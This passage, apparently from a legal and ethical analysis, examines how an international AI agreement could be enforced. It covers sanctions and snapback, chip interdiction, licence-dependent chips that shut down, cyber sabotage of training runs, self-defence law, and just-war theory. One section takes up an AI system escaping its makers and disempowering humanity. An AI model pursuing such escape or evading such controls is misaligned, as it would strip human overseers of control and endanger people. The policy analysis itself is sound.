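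The MIRI draft can't replace the Security Council because it leaves each government to decide whether to impose sanctions. Under Article XI, a party has five days to explain suspicious activity. If the Executive Council then finds a violation, it can require the party to give up AI hardware, but it can only "call for sanctions".

### The snapback procedure

In 2015 the Security Council found a way round the veto. Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and in resolution 2231 the Council lifted its sanctions in return. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so the resolution reversed the vote:

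1. A country that took part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted.
3. If it did not, the old sanctions came back automatically.

The sanctions would now return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them off, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto. They needed nine votes for the resolution and no veto from Britain, France or the United States.

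Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. The procedure restored the legal obligation, but it could not make two major powers enforce it. Russia and China called the return of sanctions unlawful and refused to recognise it.

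It did not restore inspections either. Iran had cut back its cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks on its nuclear sites in June. In early September it agreed with the Agency on how to resume cooperation, but in November, after the IAEA's board passed a critical resolution, Iran declared that agreement over.

The Council could write a similar procedure into an AI agreement. It would approve sanctions at the start, suspend them, and let them take effect if a party barred inspectors and the Council did not vote within a set time to keep them suspended. The United States and China would have to give up the protection of their vetoes in advance, and they have shown no sign of wanting to. A 30-day limit would also be too long, since 1,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The agreement would also have to specify who could start the countdown. In 2020 the United States tried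 to use snapback two years after it had left the Iran deal, and most Council members rejected its claim that it still had the right to do so. A finding by an independent body that inspectors had been kept out would be a better trigger than one government's complaint.

### How often sanctions work

The best-known study is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. In the 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 met that threshold. The 2007 edition covered more cases, but the success rate was the same, about 34%.

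Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. He judged that military force had decided 18 of the others, the target had not given in in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. That left a success rate of about 4%.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success for sanctions. Pape wanted to know whether they could replace force, so he gave them no credit when force was the better explanation. Kimberly Elliott, who worked with Hufbauer, answered in 1998 that she and her co-authors had never claimed sanctions worked alone. Pape's figure is more relevant to a government hoping that sanctions will make an air strike unnecessary, while one that plans to combine them with other pressure can be somewhat more hopeful.

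The size of the demand also matters. In the 2007 edition, sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases where the aim was a modest change of policy, against about 30% for more ambitious aims. Asking a state to let two engineers read a data centre's logs might count as modest, but demanding that it abandon a national AI project would not. In 1977 Canada stopped uranium shipments to the European Community and Japan until they accepted stricter nuclear safeguards, and both agreed within about a year. But both were Canada's allies, and allies tend to give in more readily than enemies.

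These figures may miss cases in which a country gave in to a threat before sanctions were imposed. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) corrected for this bias by including threats among the 1,412 cases they collected for 1945 to 2005. In *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho judged that UN sanctions since the end of the Cold War were effective at changing the target's behaviour about 10% of the time, and at limiting what it could do a little over a quarter of the time.

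For AI, this suggests that sanctions are more likely to slow a project than to get inspectors in. They may also take too long. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and the deal that limited the programme came more than eight years later. North Korea has built and kept nuclear weapons under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world, though MIRI cites both it and Iran as examples of how to deal with countries that defy such rules.

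### Stopping cargo

Other states can also try to intercept chips on their way to the refusing state. A country may search ships in its own ports under its own laws. On the high seas, it generally needs permission to do so from the state where the ship is registered, unless the ship has no nationality or is suspected of certain offenses, such as piracy.

A state may have permission to search a ship but no right to seize its cargo. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship that seemed to have no nationality, and found North Korean Scud missiles under a cargo of cement. The missiles were going to Yemen, and the United States let the ship continue because no law prohibited the sale. A ship carrying AI chips to a non-party would be in much the same position, unless the chips had left their country of origin illegally or the Security Council had banned the trade.

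The United States has agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries that speed up permission to board their ships. In 2017 the Security Council called on states to inspect ships suspected of carrying banned goods to or from North Korea, but only with the consent of the country where the ship was registered. A country that refused had to send the ship to a port for inspection.

Chips would be harder to intercept than missiles or oil. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 1,000 chips in servers weigh about 16 tonnes, a small fraction of what a large cargo plane can carry. A state may order a suspicious plane over its territory to land, but international aviation law forbids using weapons against civilian aircraft in flight. Seizing chips abroad without permission, or blockading a coast, might count as a use of force.

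### Chips that need permission to keep running

Smuggled chips would be less useful if they shut down automatically. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a tamper-resistant second processor that enforces agreed rules. In one version, the chip needs an operating licence that a trusted body renews regularly. If the owner barred inspectors, the body could decline to renew the licence and the chip would shut down. As with snapback, nobody would have to organise a new punishment, because the chips would stop by default.

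The designers would have to decide who could withhold a licence. If the United States could do so alone, it could switch off other countries' computers in an unrelated dispute. If withholding a licence required both the United States and China to agree, either could block action against itself, as under the MIRI draft. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each bloc disable much of the other's computing power, which would give the country behind in AI some leverage over the one ahead.

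A state that expects to refuse inspectors has little reason to buy such chips. It could use the millions of existing ordinary AI chips, try to defeat the protection, or make its own. Aarne and Petrie accept that an actor willing to break the rules openly would move its work to unrestricted chips. They argue that the system would still help if most of the world's AI chips had it, because a state that wanted to leave would need time to build a new supply, which would give others time to react.

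Even an honest government may not want its economy to depend on chips that foreigners can switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or "kill switch". Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries design the protection together, or that each build a part that checks the other's. Switching off chips could also harm civilians, because any hospital systems running on the same chips would fail along with the forbidden training unless the licence allowed them to continue.

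### Cyber operations

Some governments might prefer to disrupt a training run secretly, such as with a cyber operation. No treaty specifies when a cyber operation becomes a use of force. Many governments judge this by comparing the operation's effects with those of a physical attack. An operation that killed people or destroyed a data centre's equipment would probably count as force, while one that delayed a training run for a few days probably would not. The hardest cases fall in between, such as an operation that leaves equipment physically intact but permanently useless.

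The lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that most cyber interference with China's AI development would not amount to a use of force. They acknowledge that many people think Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, but they know of no state that has officially said so.

An operation that falls short of force can still be unlawful. International law forbids states to coerce one another on matters that each is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think carefully limited interference might avoid this rule, depending on its purpose. Sabotage intended to make a government admit inspectors looks coercive, since its purpose is to change the government's decision. But a state that has signed an agreement to admit inspectors has given up its freedom to refuse them, so it would have a weaker complaint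 than a state that has not signed. France holds that a cyber operation may violate sovereignty even without coercion, while Britain has denied that current law contains such a rule.

A prior breach could also change the legal position. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI research usually does not wrong the United States in a way that would permit countermeasures. If China joined an agreement and then expelled inspectors, it would be in breach, and a cyber operation below the level of force might qualify as a countermeasure. The operation would still have to meet the other conditions for countermeasures. Briefly stopping a training run could be reversible and proportionate, but secrecy would be hard to reconcile with the duty to give notice, and disrupting a hospital could violate human rights.

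The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues puts cyber sabotage in the same category as military strikes. Parties would agree not to retaliate against either if it met the draft's requirements. The agreement could therefore excuse some cyber operations between its members, but a non-party would keep every right to object and respond.

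## When force would be lawful

International law lets one state use force on another's territory in very few circumstances, and enforcing an inspection agreement isn't one of them. States may not use force as a countermeasure either. A government that wanted to bomb a data centre would need permission from the UN Security Council, a valid claim of self-defence or the consent of the state it was attacking. All three are hard to establish against a training run, because a government can rarely show in advance that the finished model will be used to attack anyone.

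### The ban in Article 2(4)

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Some lawyers have argued that this wording permits a quick strike that takes no land and overthrows no government. Britain used a similar argument in the *Corfu Channel* case to defend sweeping Albanian waters for mines, but the International Court of Justice rejected it, and an air raid would be a much clearer breach than minesweeping.

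The ban also covers threats. The Court said in 1996 that if a use of force would be unlawful, so is a stated readiness to carry it out. A government that threatens to destroy another's data centre unless it admits inspectors may therefore have broken the Charter before any attack. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is also void if a state joined it because of an unlawful threat of force. Iraq could not use Article 52 to challenge the inspections it accepted in 1991, because the Security Council had authorised the war that preceded them.

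*The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out the exceptions to the ban on using force, as understood by a group of international lawyers after six years of drafting. It lists self-defence, consent, Security Council authorisation, action by regional bodies with the Council's approval, and the rescue of a state's own nationals abroad. According to the manual, only a few states claim a right to use force for humanitarian purposes, such as stopping a genocide. It has no exception for enforcing a treaty.

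### Authorisation by the Security Council

As with sanctions, the Security Council must first decide under Article 39 of the Charter that there is at least a threat to the peace. Article 42 then allows it to use force by air, sea or land if it considers that sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Council doesn't have to try sanctions first, which matters if a training run will end before sanctions could have any effect.

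Under the Charter, the Council was meant to command forces that members had promised it by special agreement. No state ever made such an agreement, so the Council authorises willing states to act instead. Graham counts about 170 such authorisations since 1990, many of them renewals.

The Council could easily treat a dangerous AI project as a threat to the peace under Article 39. It has found such threats in civil wars, coups and human rights abuses, and in 2001 it called international terrorism a threat without tying it to a particular place. According to Graham, a situation is a threat to the peace whenever the Council deems it one, as long as the Council respects the Charter's purposes. The Council also does not appear to be bound by the limits of necessity that apply to self-defence. Unlike any individual state, it could therefore authorise preventive force against a training run whose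 danger was months away and uncertain, even in a state that had never joined an AI agreement.

But the Council has done little to prepare for such a decision. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that the Council has no structured access to technical advice on AI, and that the meaning of Article 39 for AI remains underdeveloped. The members would also have to agree about the danger. The United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned of a loss of human control over AI at a Council debate in September 2025. The American delegate dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" and said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The United States has since opened talks with China on superintelligence, but has not offered the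 Council a role in policing it.

The veto is the larger obstacle, as it is with sanctions, because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each use it to protect themselves or any other country. The General Assembly can't issue a binding order instead, because it can only make recommendations on matters of peace and security.

Even if the Security Council is willing to authorise force, it may act too slowly to stop a forbidden training run, which can finish within days or weeks. It authorised force to protect Libyan civilians in March 2011, about a month after the uprising began, and to free Kuwait almost four months after Iraq's invasion in 1990.

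The Council could in principle save time by authorising force in advance, to take effect if an independent body found that a state had expelled inspectors and started a forbidden training run. The United States proposed something comparable for nuclear weapons in 1946. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that no veto should protect a country that broke an agreement on atomic energy. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and the plan failed.

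### Self-defence and imminence

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a member. The attacked state may defend itself alone, or with help from other states if it requests it. Any state using force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately.

An armed attack is more serious than a minor use of force. Graham defines an armed attack as conduct that causes or is liable to cause casualties or significant physical damage. A cyber operation that kills people by shutting down life-support machines could qualify. Governments disagree about whether an operation that cripples banks or a power grid without causing injury or physical damage would also qualify.

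Lawyers have argued since 1945 over how early a state may use force. Many begin with the case of the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. In December 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into American waters, set fire to the ship and let it drift towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and said its raid had met it.

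On a strict reading of Article 51, a state may use force in self-defence only once an attack has begun, though it need not wait for the damage. It may, for example, shoot down a missile already in flight. Germany has taken roughly this position, stating in 2021 that self-defence does not cover strikes on a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack.

Other governments accept anticipatory self-defence, which is the use of force against an attack that is about to start. France accepts it against a cyberattack that is imminent, certain and serious enough, but rejects preventive self-defence. Graham finds enough state practice to support anticipatory self-defence, but no agreement on what "imminent" means. The states that accept it generally agree that force against a threat that is not imminent is unlawful.

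The most permissive reading of imminence depends on whether the victim is about to lose its last chance to stop an attack, rather than on how soon the attack will come. George Brandis, then Australia's attorney general, said in 2017 that a state may act when an attacker is clearly committed to launching an armed attack and the victim will otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. American and British officials have endorsed a related list of factors by the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem, including the probability of an attack, its likely scale and whether there will be later chances to stop it with less harm to bystanders. Bethlehem wrote the list for attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups.

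### Self-defence against a training run

Suppose a country expels inspectors and starts a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, which will take 29 days. A neighbour learns of it on the fifth day. On the strict reading, the neighbour can't use force then or even on day 28, because training a model is neither an armed attack nor the start of one.

If governments may use force in anticipation of an attack, the neighbour's case depends on what the country intends to do with the model. If the neighbour intercepted orders to use the model to open dams or disable hospitals as soon as training ends, it would have evidence of a specific armed attack, which could well be imminent by the last days of the run. On day five, however, the neighbour would still have more than three weeks for negotiation, sanctions or a non-forcible cyber operation, so it would struggle to show that it had "no choice of means".

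If the training run took three days, the neighbour would have far less time to try anything other than force. That helps to show that peaceful means would fail, but the law also requires that an attack be coming, and the speed of the run is not evidence of that.

The last-window argument fits the technology better, because the owner can copy the finished weights elsewhere, so the final hours of training could be the last chance to destroy a dangerous model. But Brandis's formula also requires that the attacker be clearly committed to attacking. A government that trains a model in order to design drugs or sell chatbots is not committed to attacking anyone, even if its project is reckless.

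Bethlehem's factors for judging whether an armed attack is imminent include scale, and a government could reasonably act on a lower probability when an attack would kill millions. Someone worried about superintelligence could argue that the harm would be so large that even a 10% chance of it should be enough to justify force. But even a highly probable laboratory accident would not satisfy Bethlehem's factors, because nobody would be attacking.

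In their Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out force in self-defence. They considered ordinary competition over AI, not a secret training run that breached a treaty. A breach would make the other side more suspicious of China's intentions, but it would not turn the training into an attack.

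### A system that escapes its makers

MIRI worries most about an accident in which a superintelligent system disempowers humanity although nobody told it to. The law of self-defence fits this case badly because it was written for attacks that people decide to make.

According to Graham, an armed attack must be deliberate. A missile fired by accident that hits another country is not an armed attack, even if it injures people, though the state that owns it may owe compensation. The International Court of Justice supported this view in *Oil Platforms* when it asked whether Iran had aimed specifically at American ships. A government that trains a model, honestly believing it can control the model, does not intend to attack another state.

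The AI system itself may not count as an attacker either. Many governments accept that a group such as al-Qaeda can carry out an armed attack without acting for a state, although Brazil and the African Union reject this. But the manual defines a non-state actor as "a person or group of persons", and an AI system is neither. If an escaped system began killing people, governments would very likely broaden the definition rather than do nothing. They would have much less reason to broaden it for a system that was still in training and might never escape.

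Some states also claim a right to defend themselves inside a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop an armed group from attacking them. The United States, Canada and Australia used this argument to justify bombing the Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. The doctrine only settles where a state may defend itself, so a government's failure to control a reckless AI company would not be enough to justify force. The state using force must still face an actual or imminent armed attack, and a refusal to admit inspectors is not one. The doctrine would strengthen the case for force if terrorists in a weak state were training a model for an attack and the authorities couldn't stop them. Terranova (2023), who examines the doctrine in light of AI, would narrow it by dropping the word "unable", which would protect a government that was trying and failing to regain control.

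A state might instead plead necessity, which excuses a breach of international law if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The peril need not come from an attacker. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn its oil before it reached the coast. No government protested, and the International Law Commission has cited the case as an example of necessity. But the crew had left, and the ship was in international waters. Under the Commission's rules, necessity also can't excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not depart from it. Most lawyers count the ban on aggressive force among these norms, so the plea would probably fail for an air raid on a foreign data centre.

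### Consent given in advance

States can consent to foreign troops on their soil, and force within the terms of that consent does not violate Article 2(4). States drafting an AI treaty might therefore try to get every party's consent in advance. Each would agree that if it expelled inspectors and began forbidden training, the others could destroy the chips.

Some treaties give advance consent to the use of force. Under a 2002 agreement, if Monaco's independence is under serious and immediate threat and its public authorities can no longer function normally, France may send in forces without asking. Graham thinks that such advance consent may still need a specific request at the time, and that a state can withdraw its consent at any time without giving a reason. Monaco would probably welcome French forces, but a government that had just expelled AI inspectors would announce that it was withdrawing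 its consent.

A treaty could declare the consent irrevocable, but under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. Supporters of the clause could answer that there is no conflict, because a state that has agreed to a strike is not the victim of unlawful force. That answer is convincing while the government still agrees, but a strike after it objects is force against an unwilling state, which the norm forbids.

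Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's duties under the Charter prevail over any conflicting duties under another treaty. An AI treaty therefore can't release its parties from Article 2(4). Under the MIRI draft, parties would also promise not to impose sanctions in response to a proper Protective Action, but they would have to break that promise if the Security Council ordered sanctions against the attacker.

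The Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus shows how such a clause can go wrong. In 1960 Cyprus agreed with Britain, Greece and Turkey that if someone breached its constitutional settlement and the three could not act together, each could "take action" solely to restore it. The treaty did not specify whether action included force. Cyprus argued before the Security Council in 1964 that Turkey's reading, which allowed force, was inconsistent with Article 2(4). In July 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens, Turkey invoked the treaty and invaded. The Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention without ruling on what the treaty meant. Turkish troops then occupied more than a third of the island and are still there.

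The African Union's Constitutive Act has a more careful clause. Article 4(h) allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state has to make the decision, so no single neighbour can act on its own judgement. It is disputed whether the Union would also need the Security Council's approval, which Article 53 of the UN Charter requires for enforcement by regional bodies.

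The Union came close to using the clause in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and gave the government 96 hours to accept it. Burundi refused, and the following month the heads of state, who had all accepted Article 4(h) on paper, declined to send troops without its agreement. Leaders asked to order a strike on a fellow member's data centre might also hesitate.

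None of this reaches a non-party, which has consented to nothing.

### The MIRI draft's appeal to Article 51

The MIRI draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter as the legal basis for its Protective Actions. According to the draft's Article XII, superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, states have a right of self-defence, and "self-defense may require pre-emptive actions" because the threat is so large and fast. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It*, the version written for the general public, makes the same argument in almost the same words.

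The argument goes from a threat to a right of self-defence without identifying an armed attack. The law of self-defence requires the attack to be imminent, but the draft lets a party act on credible evidence that a state "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at developing or deploying" superintelligence. A party could therefore bomb a laboratory that was about to start a project which might succeed years later and might then cause harm.

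The draft applies this to countries outside the agreement and, under Article XV, to those that have left it. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council acted under its own powers, which cover every UN member, and the parties to a treaty have no such power over outsiders.

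A better precedent for MIRI comes from the same early debate on atomic energy as Baruch's proposal. Graham quotes a 1946 American document which argued that "armed attack" should now include some steps taken before an atomic bomb is dropped. That December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission reported that a violation of nuclear controls might be grave enough to give rise to the right of self-defence. So serious people thought Article 51 could be read this way when the Charter was barely a year old. But they wanted the reading written into a treaty, which was never concluded. The precedent is also weaker for AI because nobody has yet built a superintelligence, while atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities.

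In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice declined to decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. MIRI could also argue from this that the law can hardly require a state to wait for extinction. But the Court was asking what a state may do once it has a right to defend itself, and did not say that fear for its survival creates that right.

Article XII could still affect how the parties respond to an attack. If they agreed beforehand which acts they would treat as dangerous, a state that attacked a project engaged in those acts might face fewer protests, and a signatory would find it awkward to call the attack unprovoked. Scher and colleagues say that states will protect themselves "regardless of precedent", and that writing the rules down makes the deterrent clearer. That is a reasonable political argument, but it does not make the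 attacks lawful.

### Osirak in 1981

After bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Israel argued that it had acted in its last window to do so. Its ambassador told the Security Council that Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons, that diplomacy had failed, and that the reactor would soon be running, after which bombing it would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

The Council rejected the argument unanimously. In Resolution 487 it strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, but it imposed no sanctions. Britain's delegate said Iraq had not carried out an armed attack and there was no "instant or overwhelming necessity".

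Members voted the same way for different reasons. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, objected that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was letting IAEA inspectors in, which supported her point. Her objection would be weaker if a state had barred inspectors from a data centre and rejected every offer of talks, but Britain's would be just as strong.

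Resolution 487 condemned one attack on one reactor. It is strong evidence of how states saw that case, but it does not set a general rule about nuclear sites, let alone data centres. Iran has since read it more broadly, telling the Council in a 2025 letter that the resolution had condemned attacks on nuclear facilities as violations of the Charter (United Nations, 2025).

### Iraq in 2003

The American and British invasion of Iraq is the closest example of a war that governments justified as enforcing inspections. They argued that the Security Council had already authorised it:

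1. In November 1990, Resolution 678 authorised "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area.
2. In April 1991, Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire, under which Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes, accept limits on its nuclear work and admit inspectors.
3. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms and gave it a final opportunity to comply.

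When Iraq failed to comply fully, the two governments said, the ceasefire lapsed and the authority of 1990 revived.

France, Russia and China replied that only the Council could decide whether Iraq's failures justified war. The American ambassador had given that view some support when the Council adopted Resolution 1441, saying that it contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity". The United States, Britain and Spain sought a further resolution in March 2003 but dropped it when they could not win enough support. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had advised privately on 7 March that there was a reasonable case for revival but that a new resolution would be the safest course. Ten days later he told Parliament, without those reservations, that the authority had revived. O'Connell (2024), in *What Remains of Law Against War*, calls the reliance on the old resolutions "among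 the weakest" justifications the United States has offered for attacking Iraq.

O'Connell's judgement seems right. The Council authorised force to deal with the occupation of Kuwait, and twelve years later two of its members used that authorisation to remove Iraq's government. If the Council ever authorises force over AI inspections, it should state what counts as a breach, who decides whether one has happened and when the authorisation expires. Otherwise, states could use a resolution passed to stop one training run as an excuse for a war ten years later.

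### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft joined nine days later. In its letter to the Security Council, Israel cited an "existential and imminent threat" but did not mention Article 51 or expressly claim self-defence, as Just Security points out. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that the attacks had no lawful basis, because the Council had not authorised them and Iran was not attacking Israel or about to do so.

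The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) reports that this time both invoked Article 51. The United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) argues that it was defending its own forces, that it was helping Israel defend itself, and that the fighting continued an armed conflict it had reported to the Security Council the previous June. The letter adds that any judgement of how imminent the threat was must take account of Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct".

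DAWN (2026), a campaign group, found that the attack failed the *Caroline* test. The United States had time to deliberate, since it had built up its forces for weeks while diplomats held three rounds of talks. The day before the bombing, Oman's mediator described a breakthrough. DAWN also reports that Pentagon officials told congressional staff that Iran had not been planning to strike American forces unless Israel attacked first.

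The best argument for the attack is probably that it didn't begin a new conflict. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* dates the conflict between Israel and Iran to at least 2024, when Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October. If the two were still at war, Israel did not need to show that another attack was imminent. But the missile attacks had ended, and even in a continuing conflict a state has to show that force is still necessary to stop an attack. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* finds the American government's letter justifying the attack on Iran unconvincing, and was written by someone who once helped draft such letters for that government.

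These arguments would give little support to a government planning to bomb a data centre. Iran had fired missiles at Israel and supplied weapons to groups that attacked American troops. A country that had only refused AI inspectors would have no comparable record unless it was already an enemy for other reasons.

Allied governments mostly avoided the legal question. After the June 2025 attacks, Britain told the Council that the United States had acted to "alleviate" the threat from Iran's nuclear programme and that British forces had not taken part. In February 2026 Britain, France and Germany again said they had not taken part. Canada and Australia went further and supported the United States in acting to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), which collects these statements, calls the attack an "unequivocal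 violation" of the Charter and criticises the allies for not saying so.

### Whether repeated breaches change the rule

Customary law can change when states act differently and come to believe that the law allows it. Someone trying to justify a strike on a data centre might therefore argue that the ban on force no longer holds, since powerful states have broken it so often. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes a pattern in which the United States treats the ban as optional.

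A breach alone doesn't change the law. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice said that a state confirms a rule if it breaks the rule but defends itself by claiming an exception the rule contains. The United States did this in its letter of March 2026 by relying on Article 51. A peremptory norm is even harder to change, because only a new norm of the same rank can replace it. O'Connell argues that the ban on war belongs to natural law, so no number of violations could weaken it. Few governments would make that claim, and the argument about exceptions doesn't depend on it.

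States have also declined a chance to widen the rule openly. In 2004, after the invasion of Iraq, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General considered whether a state should be able to act alone against a threat that is not imminent. It said the state should take its evidence to the Security Council, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". In 2005, world leaders declared the Charter's existing provisions sufficient.

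The meaning of "imminent" could change more quietly, because a treaty can take on a new meaning if its parties' later practice shows that they agree on it. The response to the attacks on Iran shows no such agreement. Iran and others condemned the attacks, and most of the American allies quoted above offered no legal view. Their silence is weak evidence of agreement because governments keep quiet for many reasons. Few governments protested when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, but Israel had offered no legal argument for them to accept or reject.

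The more immediate effect is on the consequences a government can expect for an attack. The United States joined a unanimous vote in 1981 against an ally that had bombed a reactor, but in 2026 it was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution against it. A powerful state that bombed a foreign data centre today would probably be acting unlawfully, but it could reasonably expect its allies to say only that they had taken no part.

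## When force would be morally justified

An attack can break the law and still be morally right. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's permission, an independent commission called the campaign "illegal but legitimate", because diplomacy had failed and the bombing had freed most people in Kosovo from oppression. A government that bombed a foreign data centre might hope for a similar verdict.

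### The traditional conditions

Philosophers usually judge wars by a list of conditions that began in Christian theology and now goes by the name of just-war theory:

- Just cause: the war answers a grave wrong, normally an unjust attack.
- Right intention: the state fights for that cause and not for some other gain.
- Legitimate authority: someone with the right to decide on war has decided on it.
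- Last resort: peaceful methods have failed or would probably fail.
- Prospect of success: the war has a reasonable chance of achieving its aim.
- Proportionality: the harm done is not excessive in relation to what the war achieves.

AI makes just cause and proportionality especially hard to judge, while the other conditions raise more familiar problems. A state that bombs a data centre mainly to protect its own companies' lead lacks the right intention, and one that attacks after the developer has copied the finished weights elsewhere has little prospect of success. On authority, Lango (2005), in *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations*, would allow preventive attacks only with the Security Council's approval, while Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane have proposed a new institution to supervise them.

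The last-resort condition does not require a state to try every peaceful method before using force. Lango follows the usual view that a state can skip methods it has no reasonable expectation will work. He would also let it skip peaceful methods if the delay would greatly increase the danger. If a training run takes 29 days, a government has time to offer neutral inspectors and ask for a pause. If the run takes three days, the government might satisfy the condition after a single rejected offer.

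### Striking before an attack

Michael Walzer, the best-known modern writer on just war, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may strike first, even when an attack is not imminent, if it faces a "sufficient threat". This requires that the enemy show a manifest intent to injure, that it be preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and that waiting would greatly magnify the risk. Walzer thought Israel met this standard in 1967, when Egypt had expelled UN peacekeepers, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and massed troops in Sinai. He did not think a country's growing strength alone justified attacking it.

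A secret training run could meet the second and third parts of this test, but it would usually fail the first, because the people running it want a useful model and don't intend to injure anyone.

In 2004, David Luban feared that a general permission for preventive war would make wars too common, so he argued for allowing it only against rogue states. By this he meant militaristic states with an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing capacity to do serious harm. An attack by such a state may be so likely that its victim can treat it as imminent without knowing when it will come. North Korea might fit this description if it began a large training run, but a peaceful democracy training AI to find new medicines would not, even though an accident there could kill just as many people.

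Vergara argues in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* that the certainty of an attack matters more than how soon it would come. He compares a 5% chance of attack in three days with a 95% chance of attack in ten years. In both cases, the victim can defend itself only by striking now. He finds force easier to justify against the more distant attack, which seems right. He also concludes that an uncertain threat is never a just cause for war. On that view, a state could not justly bomb a training run that had a 5% chance of killing everyone, even on the run's last day.

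Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, is more permissive. He imagines a neighbour who has attacked your family before, has sworn to do it again and has just taken delivery of a mortar. No police will come, and once he fires it will be too late. Dipert thinks you may attack him first if your evidence is very strong, even if you don't know whether he will fire tomorrow or next month. In his view, people require imminence mainly because waiting usually brings better evidence. His rough formula for how far an attack is justified is

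probability of the enemy's attack × harm it would do × danger of waiting,

where each of the three must pass a minimum of its own.

The neighbour's record and his oath make this example persuasive. Suppose instead that he has never threatened anyone and is building a small nuclear reactor in his garage, which he sincerely believes is safe. You might still be entitled to stop him, but it is less clear what he has done to lose his right not to be killed.

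### Whether people who have not attacked can be liable

In just-war theory, a person is liable to attack if he has lost his right not to be attacked because of his part in a wrongful threat. Soldiers carrying out an unjust attack are the standard example. A preventive war begins before any such attack, and Walzer objects that it kills soldiers engaged in "entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities".

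McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, tests this complaint with the case of a five-year-old who has a rare combination of genes. More than 99% of people with these genes become serial killers, whatever treatment they get. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to keep the child away from other people for life. But this would wrong him, because he has done nothing, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could arrange.

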